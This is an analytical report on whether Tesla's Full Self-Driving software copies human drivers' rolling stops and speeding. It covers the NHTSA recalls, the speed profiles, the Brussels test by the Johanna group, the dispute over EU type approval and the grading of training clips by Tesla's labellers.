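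If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop. Motor Authority reports that the driver had to select a profile called Assertive, so both Tesla and the owner chose the violation.

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function and decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 cars. It disabled the function through a software update, starting with firmware 2021.44.30.15. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla told owners that later FSD Beta releases would also leave the function out.

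Tesla told NHTSA that it knew of no collisions or injuries related to the function. According to Insurance Journal (2022), Musk wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" and that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the way was clear. The car may typically have slowed that much, but the function allowed up to 5.6 mph. A car moving that fast would have counted as not stopping at all in the Federal Highway Administration's study of rural junctions.

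The seven conditions resemble the circumstances in which people roll through stops. A video from 2021 could show a Tesla rolling through an empty junction and stopping at a busy one because its code listed these conditions, but a policy that had inherited the habit from human drivers would be expected to behave the same way. Without the software version, such a video can't be used as evidence that the car copied human drivers.

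### The second recall

A year later, Tesla had to address its cars' behaviour at stop signs again. On 25 January 2023, NHTSA told Tesla it had concerns about FSD Beta in four situations, and Tesla agreed to a recall on 7 February. The recall covered 362,758 cars and every version of FSD Beta before the one with the remedy. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), Tesla described the stop-sign problem as the "perceived duration of the vehicle's static position", particularly when no other road users were at the junction. NHTSA said more plainly that the cars did not come to a complete stop, as reported in Fortune (2023).

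Tesla and NHTSA may be describing different faults. Tesla's wording fits a car that stops too briefly, while NHTSA's fits a car that never quite stops. The two would be hard to tell apart from the roadside, and the filing contains no measurements that would settle it. Tesla left the cause blank. It did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and said it was acting "out of an abundance of caution". It promised an update that would improve the manoeuvres but did not explain how. It had found 18 warranty claims that might relate to any of the four situations, and knew of no injuries.

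Both recalls concern software from before version 12, when programmers still wrote much of the driving code, so neither shows that a car inherited the habit. Because of them, though, Tesla needed version 12 to stop fully. Neither filing sets a minimum time for the car to stay stopped, which matters for the later complaints.

### What Musk said about full stops

During the Palo Alto drive in August 2023, Musk gave a figure of 5%, and Elluswamy 0.5%, for drivers who come to a complete stop at stop signs. According to Notebookcheck's account of Musk's remarks, the rest usually creep at a few miles per hour while looking around. Notebookcheck and Kothari both paraphrase the exchange, and it is unclear from their versions whether the 0.5% is the share of individual approaches that end in a complete stop or the share of drivers who stop completely at every sign.

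The difference affects how large a correction Tesla needed. If only 0.5% of approaches end in a full stop, each recorded full stop would need 199 times the weight of a roll for the two to balance in training. It would need 19 times the weight at Musk's 5%, and about three times at the 24% that journalists counted in Connecticut. If the 0.5% instead describes drivers who stop at every sign, full stops could be fairly common in the recordings, and a mild correction might have been enough.

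What Tesla did about the rolling stops is even less clear, because Musk's remark about training the car to satisfy regulators, as Kothari reports it, does not specify a method. Engineers could have searched for clips of full stops, given those clips more weight, or discarded or relabeled the clips of rolling stops. Mobileye's executives later wrote that Tesla had to remove the rolling stops from its data, but neither account of the drive includes that claim.

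The remarks show that Tesla had looked at how people behave at stop signs and decided not to let ordinary drivers' habits determine how the car behaves. They do not establish what proportion of the stops in the training set were full stops, before or after the correction.

The correction had not fully worked by then, since the car rolled over the marker at one stop sign during the same drive. *Elon Musk's Sneak Peek at Tesla Full Self-Driving V12, “Nothing But Nets”* concluded that the car had learned a "California creep" and noted that the same behaviour had led to an earlier recall. The behaviour was much the same, but if version 12 had no code for stop signs, as Musk claimed, the recalled function cannot have caused it. The car more likely copied the habit from human drivers, though a single roll on a pixelated stream is weak evidence.

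### Version 12 and the long wait

Some users outside Tesla's demonstrations complained of the opposite problem, that version 12 was too hesitant. Tony Tong, an early user quoted in Torque News' *Tesla Inching Closer To Autonomy With "Next-Level" FSD Version 12*, wrote that the car seemed to wait five seconds at every stop sign, although he knew the real time was shorter. He pressed the accelerator each time to get it moving. Another owner, Beck, was generally enthusiastic about version 12 but complained that it hesitated and crept forward for far too long. In July 2024, autoevolution reported that versions 12.4.2 and 12.4.3 could stay stuck at stop signs with no traffic around.

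These are owners' impressions, and none includes a timed measurement. A driver who normally rolls through stop signs will find even a brief full stop slow. Still, a car that just copied most drivers would not have drawn such complaints.

Weighting full stops heavily could produce long waits because the car would depend on a small and unusual group of drivers. In an invented example, 1,000 recordings of an empty junction contain five full stops. Three of the drivers waited one second, and two, who were perhaps checking a map, waited six. Giving each full stop 199 times the weight of a roll would raise the two slow drivers' share of the total weight from 0.2% to 20%.

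The weighting brings the car to a standstill. The network can learn what to do next only from the five drivers who stopped, because the 995 who rolled were never stationary at the line. The five stood still for a total of 15 seconds, and the two slow drivers account for 12 of those seconds. At the 36 frames per second that Notebookcheck gives for the cameras, that is 540 stationary frames, and a driver sets off in only five of them.

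A policy that sampled its action from these frames would wait three seconds on average, three times as long as most of the drivers who stopped. One that picked the likeliest action in every frame might never leave, because the driver's next action was nearly always to stay put. It would need another cue, such as how long it had already waited. With an exact count of that time, it would set off after one second, as three of the five drivers did. A network that lacks such a cue or uses it badly would probably get stuck at empty junctions. The cloned policies that Codevilla and colleagues tested had a similar tendency to remain stationary.

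The choice of clips could lengthen the waits further, because full stops are much easier to find at busy junctions, where drivers often wait for cross traffic. If a driver waited for a car outside the cameras' view, the clip shows a long wait at a junction that looks empty.

Creeping may have a more ordinary explanation. At junctions where buildings block the view, people tend to reach their lowest speed beyond the line, where they can see. A car trained to stop at the line must then edge forward to look, so the manoeuvre takes longer even if the car does nothing wrong. Tesla could also have set a cautious standard for when to go. During the Palo Alto drive, Musk denied that any code made the car wait a certain number of seconds, according to Tesmanian, but he was describing an unreleased build. Heavy weighting therefore remains a plausible but unproven cause of the long waits.

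Owners' reactions could in turn teach the car to roll through stops again. Tong pressed the accelerator at every sign, which tells Tesla that the driver wanted to leave sooner. If Tesla trains on such corrections without checking them against the law, it will get many that shorten stops and few that lengthen them, since drivers who roll through stops themselves seldom intervene when the car does.

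### Reports on versions 13 and 14

No regulator seems to have found that later versions of FSD roll through stop signs. NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations, opened in October 2025, covers all versions of FSD, but its main categories are red lights, opposing lanes and turn lanes. Some complaints in the opening notice allege that a car "failed to stop fully", but they concern traffic signals. NHTSA kept the option of considering other kinds of violation if evidence of them emerged.

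NHTSA's letter to Tesla that December does not mention rolling stops either, but its definition of the alleged defect is broad enough to include a wrong response to any traffic sign. The agency also asked Tesla to explain the design and performance of its "Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control" feature. The absence of rolling stops from the list is weak evidence that the cars stop properly, because the investigation grew out of complaints, crash reports and media reports, and few owners are likely to complain to a regulator about rolling slowly across an empty junction.

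Tesla has published one large systematic test, but its summary does not report how often the cars stopped fully at stop signs. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence prepared for European approval, describes more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities. The cars passed 99.2% of the tests at intersections and 98.9% at roundabouts. A car that rolled at walking pace might well pass such a test, unless the criteria require the wheels to stop. Tesla also writes that the network learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", but does not explain whether rolling through an empty junction counts as high-quality driving.

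The remaining evidence is mainly individual videos, and most of it concerns Mad Max, a speed profile that Tesla reintroduced on 16 October 2025 with version 14.1.2. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla's 'Mad Max' FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) reports that within 24 hours people had posted videos of cars in this profile rolling through stop signs. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* repeats a similar report from Electrek. By December, Fast Company (2025) stated as a general fact that Teslas in this mode "will roll through stop signs".

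Several articles can rest on the same few clips, and those clips are not a representative sample, because people post videos of a car running a stop sign but rarely of one stopping. The reports make it likely that version 14.1.2 sometimes rolled through stop signs in this profile, but they don't show how often.

NHTSA's response was also milder than some headlines. Shepardson (2025) reported in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode* that the agency was seeking information from Tesla. NHTSA declined to give Fast Company an update on the inquiry.

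A network that can read a stop sign may still have learned to roll past it, so Jalopnik is wrong to infer from the cameras' ability to read stop signs that Tesla's FSD must be "deliberately choosing to break the law". The release notes quoted by EVXL list higher speeds, more frequent lane changes and a stronger effect of the profile on behaviour, but the quoted passages do not mention stop signs. Tesla may have intended the rolls, or it may have trained the profile on assertive drivers who also rolled through stop signs. The higher speed alone may also have been enough, since people who speed on the approach to a stop sign are less likely to stop.

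A tester could check whether the driving profile causes the rolling stops by driving the same software version through the same empty junctions in each profile and logging the wheel speed at the stop line. If the car stopped in the milder profiles but rolled through in Mad Max, the profile would be the cause, although only Tesla could say whether anyone intended it.

Little is known about how version 13 handles stop signs, since neither NHTSA's documents nor Tesla's summary gives a result for it. The fatal crash in Buena Vista is not evidence about version 13 either, because the records Lambert matched do not show which system was driving.

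### Removing a habit that most drivers share

The long waits are the best public evidence that Tesla can train a car not to copy a habit most drivers have. Few human drivers wait at an empty junction long enough to make a passenger want to press the accelerator. Something in Tesla's training moved version 12 well away from what most drivers do, and Musk's account suggests that the most likely cause was a deliberate correction. It is unknown whether Tesla did this through its choice of data alone.

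The case also suggests that adding clips of full stops is an imprecise way to specify what the car should do. The law requires the wheels to stop, while passengers and the drivers behind want the car to leave promptly once the way is clear. A clip of a full stop also includes the wait that followed, so giving the clip more weight reinforces both. Engineers who want the stop without the wait have to select clips that show both a full stop and a prompt departure, which leaves them with fewer examples, or correct the timing some other way.

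A correction to one version may not carry over to the next. New recordings of ordinary drivers bring most drivers' habit of rolling through stop signs back into the data, and a new profile can change which of those drivers the car resembles. Tesla would need to measure full stops again for every release and every profile. It had a strong reason to check stop signs because NHTSA had already forced two recalls, but most other habits that drivers share have never led to one.

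## Speeding

Drivers exceed the speed limit so often that a policy trained on their recordings will probably speed too. Teslas running FSD do speed, but that is weak evidence that the policy learned it from human drivers, because Tesla also lets owners choose to exceed the limit and the cars sometimes use the wrong limit. All three causes can affect a car's speed at the same time.

### What sets the car's speed

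A network trained on recorded paths learns speed along with steering. With nothing to restrain it, it would drive down a street at roughly the speed of the recorded drivers on similar-looking streets. Engineers can put a ceiling on that speed. In its simplest form,

v = min(c, (1 + k)L),

where v is the car's speed, c the speed the network copied from drivers, L the speed limit the car is using, and k the speed offset. Tesla has not published how its software combines these quantities, and the real arrangement is surely more complicated.

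On a street with a 30 mph limit where the recorded drivers usually drove at 36 mph, the car's speed depends on the offset, which is how far above the limit it is allowed to go. The car does 30 mph with no offset, 33 mph with a 10% offset and 36 mph with a 20% offset. A larger offset doesn't make it go faster, because 36 mph is the speed it copied. The full extent of the learned speeding is therefore visible only when the offset is at least 20%.

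Now suppose the car wrongly uses a limit of 50 mph on the same street, with no offset. The ceiling rises to 50 mph, and the car drives at 36 because it learned that speed from human drivers. It would not have sped if it had used the correct limit or if those drivers had kept to 30.

According to Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the car sets its speed using the selected speed profile, navigation data, posted limits, the speed of other vehicles and historical data from other Teslas. The last two can lead the car to copy human speeding even if it didn't learn to speed in training. If the historical data include how fast Teslas usually travel on a road, owners who speed there may raise the speed of FSD cars that come later, and removing speeders from the training set would not prevent this. A car that matches surrounding traffic will also speed if the drivers around it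 do. This is closer to a designed violation than to an inherited habit because engineers chose to use those speeds, although human drivers determine how far the car exceeds the limit.

### From a driver-set maximum to speed profiles

Until version 14, owners could set the maximum speed themselves. An October 2025 complaint to NHTSA, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11695916* (2025), gives 10% or 15% above the posted limit as examples of what version 13 allowed. The complainant, who had a 2026 Model Y, wrote that version 14.1.3 no longer had the option, and that in the Standard profile the car often sped on highways and changed lanes aggressively to pass slower vehicles.

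Version 14 has five speed profiles instead, which the manual describes as follows.

| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Under the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with very few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, matching the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

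Only the description of the Sloth profile mentions the speed limit. The description of Standard refers to other traffic, so a car in that profile will probably speed where most drivers do. An owner who selects Standard therefore accepts some speeding but doesn't set the amount.

It is unclear whether a profile works mainly as a speed ceiling or as a learned style of driving. A driver writing in Teslarati about version 14.2.1 thought that each profile had a preset maximum, which in Hurry appeared to be 10 mph over the limit. But the profiles also change between updates, sometimes considerably, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some owners complained that Standard was too fast, while others found that Mad Max sometimes drove below the limit, which a ceiling above the limit would not explain. Perhaps each profile combines a ceiling with a learned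 style, and retraining alters the style.

A tester could check whether a driving profile adds a fixed margin to the speed limit or reflects what drivers do by using it on several empty roads that have the same limit but different usual speeds. The car should go about the same speed on all of them if the margin is fixed, but its speed should vary with the road if the profile reflects what drivers do.

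The Mad Max profile drew the most attention. Magid's newspaper column *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* mentions reports that a car in this profile may reach 85 mph. Other profiles may reach that speed too, since according to the manual, drivers can switch FSD on below 85 mph in any profile. Magid avoided Mad Max but tried the other four profiles, and he objected that drivers could no longer set a maximum speed.

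Many owners wanted the speed control back. One driver argued in Electrek in July 2026 that someone who is responsible for the car's speed needs a way to set it, and that a preset cannot account for what a driver knows about a particular street. He said he would use FSD on the highway and drive on side streets himself until Tesla restored the control. He had a point about responsibility, because the driver pays the fine when a supervised Tesla speeds.

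In August 2026, Elluswamy refused to bring back max speed control in FSD. "Max speed control is an anti pattern," he wrote on X, as quoted in EVANNEX's *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD*. In software engineering, an anti-pattern is a common solution that causes more trouble than it saves. He added that Tesla was working on "better learning of user's implied preferences". He didn't say in the post why he considers the control an anti-pattern. One possible reason is that few recorded drivers drove well below the speed of surrounding traffic, so the network has few examples to learn from.

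A car that learns its owner's preferences could pick up speeding from that one driver. Suppose an owner likes to do 40 mph in a 30 zone and presses the accelerator whenever FSD slows to the limit. Previously, she had to choose a speed offset, which the screen displayed. If the software infers from her use of the pedal that she prefers 40, the car may speed without her or an engineer having selected that speed. Whether this happens depends on the cap Tesla puts on what the car may learn, and Elluswamy did not mention one.

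### The Johanna test in Brussels

Some of the most specific outside evidence on FSD's speed comes from Johanna, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety. Its testers drove about 400 km over three days in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). Brussels is a demanding place for such a test because its speed limits vary. The general limit is 30 km/h, but it is 50 or 70 on certain major roads and 20 in shared residential streets, according to Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*.

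*Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), a summary by the group johanna.be, reports that FSD exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h segments tested in the Brussels region. It averaged 44 km/h in those segments, and more where traffic flowed freely. The summary cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h. In shared residential streets, the car exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 42% of cases.

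Much of this speeding may have happened because the car used the wrong limit. In many of the 30 zones, it read the roadside sign correctly but then displayed a limit of 50 on its screen. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the screen showed a wrong limit in 90% of zones. If that percentage and the 55% refer to the same stretches of road, the car both displayed a wrong limit and sped on at least 45% of them, which is more than four-fifths of the stretches where it sped.

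A car keeping to a limit of 50 km/h could easily average 44 km/h, so most of the Brussels speeding looks like a fault. The cameras had read the signs, so the software probably replaced the posted limit with another, such as one from an outdated map or the usual 50 km/h limit for Belgian towns.

The wrong limit can't be the whole explanation, because by the same arithmetic the screen was also wrong in more than three-quarters of the stretches where the car did not speed. Something else kept the car to 30 there, perhaps traffic, a narrow street or a speed learned from drivers on similar streets. The car may also have learned the 44 km/h from drivers. If recorded drivers usually do about 44 on streets that look like this one, a ceiling of 50 would let the car do the same. Engineers could test this by correcting the limit in the car's software and repeating the drive. They should also repeat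 it with the limit removed, to see how fast the network drives.

The speed offset could account for some of the remainder. Tesla still allowed offsets of up to 50% in Europe that July, so a car that correctly identified a 30 km/h zone could drive at up to 45 km/h, almost exactly the average Johanna measured. The group's summary does not give the offset its testers used. This explanation applies only where the car was using the right limit, which it did in fewer than one in five of the speeding stretches, if the two percentages are comparable.

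FSD sped often, but not unusually often compared with human drivers. Between 35% and 75% of drivers exceed the limit on urban roads in Europe, depending on the country (Global Road Safety Facility, 2023). Most cars at the English 20 mph (about 30 km/h) sites were also speeding, but few by more than 10 mph. When FSD sped in Brussels, it was nearly 9 mph over the limit on average, which is probably more than most English drivers who speed. These comparisons are loose because the human figures are based on vehicles, while Johanna counted stretches of road. The right comparison would be with people driving the same streets at the same times of day.

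The test also covered cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists and sets a limit of 30 km/h. FSD did not display the correct limit on any of the six streets tested. It repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, and the supervisor had to abort several attempts. As with the fines in China, the network could have learned this from law-abiding drivers elsewhere, so it is probably a fault.

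Johanna, an advocacy group, published the report before an EU vote then planned for 6 October, and asked the authorities in Flanders and the Netherlands to reconsider their approvals. Its sample is small, and neither its summary nor the news report gives the software version. However, the group released video clips of some of the violations, and it said the car drove cautiously and courteously around pedestrians and cyclists, often yielding to them unprompted. That behavior fits a network trained on considerate drivers. It also makes it unlikely that the car sped because of a general failure to detect people or interpret the street.

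Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions about the test. A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry called FSD "a learning system" that adapts as it processes new information, and said the driver remains fully responsible. But if the drivers it learns from also speed in 30 km/h zones, FSD could keep doing so even after Tesla fixes the display.

### The dispute over European approval

In the United States, FSD can speed without a regulator's advance approval. In Europe, carmakers need type approval, an official finding that a vehicle or system meets the rules, before they can sell it. The relevant rules for Tesla are in UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist with driving while the driver stays in control. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law allows exemptions for new technology that is incompatible with such rules if the manufacturer shows at least an equivalent level of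 safety.

The last of the five exemptions Tesla requested would let FSD raise its maximum speed to suit surrounding traffic, "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit". By Tesla's own written account, then, at least some of the car's speeding in Europe is a designed violation. European owners do not get the five profiles. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) reports that they had two other functions: Contextual Max Speed, which adjusts to the flow of traffic, and Speed Offset, which lets the driver set a margin above the limit.

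On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted Tesla's FSD Supervised a provisional approval, which is valid in the Netherlands and which other EU countries can recognise. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 of the authority's own test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with FSD in Europe. RDW checked Tesla's statistical analysis independently and now requires monthly instead of annual reports. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

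That evidence is substantial, but little of what RDW has published directly concerns speeding. RDW does not define a relevant incident in its explanation, and a car doing 44 km/h in a 30 zone usually does not appear in incident statistics. RDW could answer the critics better by comparing the cars' recorded speeds with the true limits on the same roads.

Tesla analysed 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which FSD exceeded the speed limit it had detected. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was going no faster than the median of the vehicles around it. In 99.9% of cases, or all but about one of the 708, it was going no faster than the fastest of them.

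If the figures are right, FSD seldom drives much faster than the traffic around it. They do not show how often it speeds, because Tesla selected only moments when it was already speeding. They also leave out the main problem in Brussels. A car doing 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone that it has detected as a 50 km/h zone is not exceeding its detected limit, so it could never appear in the sample. A car that had learned its speed from human drivers would also keep pace with the median driver, so the study cannot distinguish a designed adjustment to traffic from a copied habit.

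newmobility.news reported concern that Tesla's wider safety statistics reflected American roads, traffic conditions and laws, and that nobody had independently established whether they applied in Europe. Norway's road authority called them "self-produced" and said they were hard to relate to official accident statistics. This criticism applies less to RDW's assessment, which compared FSD test cars driven in Europe with recent Teslas without the system.

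On 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, where EU countries vote on such approvals. It warned against "allowing automated systems to systematically exceed legal speed limits" and recommended a vote against FSD unless Tesla removed its ability to speed. Finland and Norway also raised concerns. Denmark and Estonia still recognised the Dutch approval, reasoning that the driver is responsible for keeping to the limit, although an Estonian official said speeding remained a concern.

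The argument from responsibility works well for an offset, which the driver sets knowingly. It is weaker when the system misreads the limit, because a driver who trusts the screen may not realise there is anything to correct. In a 30 zone in Brussels, the screen showed the supervising driver a limit of 50. Johanna compared this to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50.

In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, an independent road-safety organisation in Brussels, called on the European Commission and member states to reject both speed functions on legal grounds. The wording of the exemption Tesla requested lends this some support. It covers adjusting the maximum speed to surrounding traffic, but a driver can set an offset before there is any traffic to match, so such an offset would seem to need a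 separate justification.

The Council also objected to the procedure. Once the EU authorises a system under Article 39, Article 40 requires the Commission to take immediate steps to adapt the rules. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that a vote on one company's product therefore becomes a decision on how Europe regulates assisted driving in general, and that the committee makes this decision in private. If the adapted rules kept the exemption for speed, later systems from other carmakers might not need their own exemption to exceed the limit.

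RDW has defended the need for exemptions more generally. In *ADAS L2 developments*, a set of slides from June 2026, Gouweleeuw and Mostert of RDW wrote that end-to-end systems sometimes "cannot practically be bound by specific limits". This may be true of some requirements, since a network that plans a whole manoeuvre at once does not easily fit rules written for separate steps. The argument is much less convincing for the maximum speed, because Tesla lowered that maximum a few months later.

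### The cut from 50% to 10%

On 3 November 2026, RDW said that it had approved changes requested by Tesla, including a cut in the permitted excess over the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Drivers must now hold the steering wheel above 130 km/h, and the speed offset returns to zero each time the car starts (Jakobi, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving*), so an owner who wants to speed has to choose to do so on every trip.

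In a 30 km/h zone that the car identifies correctly, the speed ceiling falls from 45 km/h to 33. On most such streets, the old ceiling let the car drive at whatever speed it had learned. Lowering it should prevent nearly all inherited speeding there, without changing the network or its training data. However, if the cap covers only the offset, Contextual Max Speed might still let the car go faster in traffic.

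Cutting the offset achieves far less when the car uses the wrong limit. If the car applies a limit of 50 km/h in a 30 zone, its maximum speed falls from 75 km/h to 55, and would still be 50 with no offset. The car that averaged 44 km/h in Brussels could do so again. Tesla has reduced the speeding it built into the settings, where regulators could see it, but the use of wrong limits, which Johanna found, needs a different fix.

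The cut also falls short of the Swedish Transport Administration's April request, since the car can still exceed the limit by design. France had been among the most vocal critics but decided that the changes were enough for a yes vote. Its transport minister announced the decision on 4 December, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France also asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads.

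The committee had not voted by then. Its next meeting, on 15 December, is the first with a possible vote on the agenda. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. By early December, twelve states had recognised the Dutch approval. Most were small, and Germany was not among them. Recognising the approval does not commit a country to voting yes. As of June, Estonia had recognised it but had not decided how to vote. If the committee rejects the system, the national approvals lapse after six months. Jakobi cites a letter in which the Commission said everyone involved still considered further technical changes necessary before an EU-wide release, so the speed functions may change again.

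### Driverless Teslas in Austin and in school zones

In a car without a driver, nobody on board can be responsible for choosing a speed offset or correcting a misread limit. Tesla began a paid robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys. Each still had a human observer in the front seat (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis*, 2025). Videos soon appeared online of one car using the wrong lane and another reportedly speeding, and NHTSA asked Tesla for more information (CBT News, *Tesla faces safety questions after Austin robotaxi rollout*).

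The reported speeding could have had any of the three causes. Neither account gives the software version, how far the car exceeded the limit, or what limit it was using. A passenger's video can sometimes narrow this down if it shows the car's screen. If the screen shows the correct limit and a higher speed, a misread sign is unlikely, and the car was speeding either because Tesla allowed a margin above the limit or because Tesla had not capped a learned speed. In either case, Tesla was operating a dozen cars in one city and could have capped their speed at the limit.

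School zones often have a lower speed limit that applies only at certain hours. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless cars exceed this limit when it is in force. On 9 October, the agency opened a file, DP26010, to decide whether to grant the petition. The file covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs from the 2026 model year.

NHTSA lists four reports, with no crashes or injuries. Three are social media videos that the petitioner supplied. The fourth may be the petition itself, which has its own complaint number, so there may be only three incidents. Petitions of this kind come from members of the public, and opening a file on one does not mean that the agency has found a defect. As of 13 October, NHTSA had not decided whether to open a full investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in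 School Zones* (2026).

Experience with the supervised system suggests that speeding in school zones may come from a fault, even though human drivers speed there too. Reporting on a 100-day road test, the University of Queensland (2026) says the person supervising had to intervene more than 90% of the time at time-restricted limits such as school zones. Once, the car kept to a school-zone limit in the evening, long after the school had closed. Drivers who ignore school zones could teach a network to speed through them, but are unlikely to teach it to slow down there at night. Errors in both directions suggest that the system did not correctly detect when the limit applied. However, the test used FSD on Australian roads, and its software may differ from that of the American robotaxis.

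Imitation may contribute to this fault even if every recorded driver obeyed the law. A school-zone limit might apply for only two or three hours on a school day, so most recordings would show cars lawfully passing the sign at the ordinary limit. A network that cannot tell when the lower limit applies would learn to pass at the ordinary limit all day. Elluswamy listed video, the route and the car's own motion among the network's inputs, but not the time. The cameras could see a flashing beacon, but if a sign only lists the hours, the network would need a clock or help from the map, and more recordings of careful drivers would not provide either.

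## Choosing which drivers to copy

More recordings of careful drivers could keep a car from learning to roll through stop signs, if its developers can find enough drivers who stop, but they cannot give the car information such as the time of day. In 2015, Musk said that everyone who used Autopilot became an "expert trainer" for the system (Fortune, 2015). By 2023, however, Tesla had people grading clips of its customers' driving so that the network would learn only from the good ones. This requires someone to define good driving, and a person can meet most definitions while speeding every day.

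### Drivers, trips and clips

Developers can select whole drivers, whole trips or single clips. Selecting drivers helps more when drivers differ more in their habits. Suppose that drivers roll through stop signs on 80% of approaches. If 80 of 100 drivers always roll and the other 20 always stop, training on only those 20 removes the habit. But if every driver rolls 80% of the time, any group of them has the same rate, so choosing among them doesn't help. Real drivers fall somewhere in between, so selecting good ones should reduce the habit but not eliminate it.

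The same person also drives differently from one trip to the next. Lang Xianpeng, who leads automated driving at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, pointed out in 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* (2025) that people drive more safely and comfortably with their families in the car. A developer could keep those trips and discard the ones where the same owner is late and rushing to work. Keeping only trips without violations would leave very little data, though, since few drivers stop fully at every stop sign. Neither Tesla nor Li Auto seems to have described selecting trips in this way.

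Selecting clips is more precise than selecting drivers. Engineers can discard one rolling stop from an otherwise careful trip, or keep a well-judged merge by someone who sped a minute earlier. But they must be able to recognise a violation from the clip to discard it. Li Auto's clips last several seconds, and the driver may have passed the last speed limit sign long before. A grader would then need the limit from a map, which may be out of date. A few wrong limits hardly matter over 10,000 km of one person's driving, so persistent speeding is easier to detect in a driver's long-term record than in a clip.

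### What Tesla told its labellers

Tesla has described selecting which clips of human driving to learn from. According to a passage from Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted by Greenspun, the project had analysed 10 million frames of customers' video by early 2023. Isaacson asks whether the result would be only as good as the average driver. Shroff, the engineer who had pitched the idea, says no, "because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Labellers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do".

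Uber's stars come from passengers, who mostly care about a smooth and pleasant ride. Few would deduct a star for driving 5 mph over the limit or rolling gently through an empty junction, and some might deduct one for dawdling. A labeller who followed Musk's instruction literally could therefore give a rolling stop full marks. Tesla's grading guidelines may also include rules about traffic law, but the company has not published them.

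People can grade only a tiny part of what Tesla's cars record. The fleet generates 500 years of driving each day, or about 4.4 million hours. According to Reuters (2026), Tesla's labelling staff in Utah grew to about 300 before the Austin robotaxi launch. Quartz reports that Tesla expects labellers to be active in the software for five to seven and a half hours. If all 300 spent seven and a half hours watching clips at normal speed, they would watch 2,250 hours, or about one two-thousandth of a day's driving. Software must therefore do most of the selecting, and the labellers' grades can affect the selection of clips they haven't watched only if software learns from those grades.

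Labellers could also miss many violations. Tesla doesn't require previous experience in AI or data labelling, according to one of its recruiting pages. That is reasonable for drawing lane lines, but judging driving also requires knowing the traffic law where the clip was filmed. Quartz describes workers who see clips from several countries in a single workflow, while software estimates how long each clip should take. Under those conditions, a labeller could easily miss a banned turn in an unfamiliar country.

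In a 2024 Business Insider report quoted by Quartz, some labellers said Tesla had told them to ignore "No Turn on Red" or "No U-Turn" signs. Seven of the workers interviewed said Tesla at times took a relaxed view of road rules. The report drew on interviews with 17 current and former workers, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs*. One former worker thought the aim was to make the car drive like a human and not like a robot following rules. Neither InsideEVs nor Quartz includes a response from Tesla.

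InsideEVs writes that the instruction concerned Autopilot, but the workers were more likely preparing data for FSD, since basic Autopilot does not turn at junctions. Neither account makes clear when they received the instruction, and its effect depends on the date. Before version 12, a hand-written planner could use labelled signs, so leaving some unlabelled would have been a way to permit illegal turns. An end-to-end system learns the turn from the recorded path, so the instruction would have had its main effect if graders approved clips of drivers who turned despite the sign. The car would then have learned the habit from human drivers because Tesla had decided to allow it.

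Reuters interviewed nine former labellers, who had marked good and bad driving and passed problems on to engineers. Five said that clips of FSD regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority. One said that cars often exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced Mad Max. Another recalled a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone, though a misread sign could explain that. Reuters did not see the footage, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions.

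These clips show the software driving, so they are only indirect evidence of how Tesla grades human drivers. Still, a company that treats speeding by its own cars as a minor problem would probably not discard recordings of human speeders.

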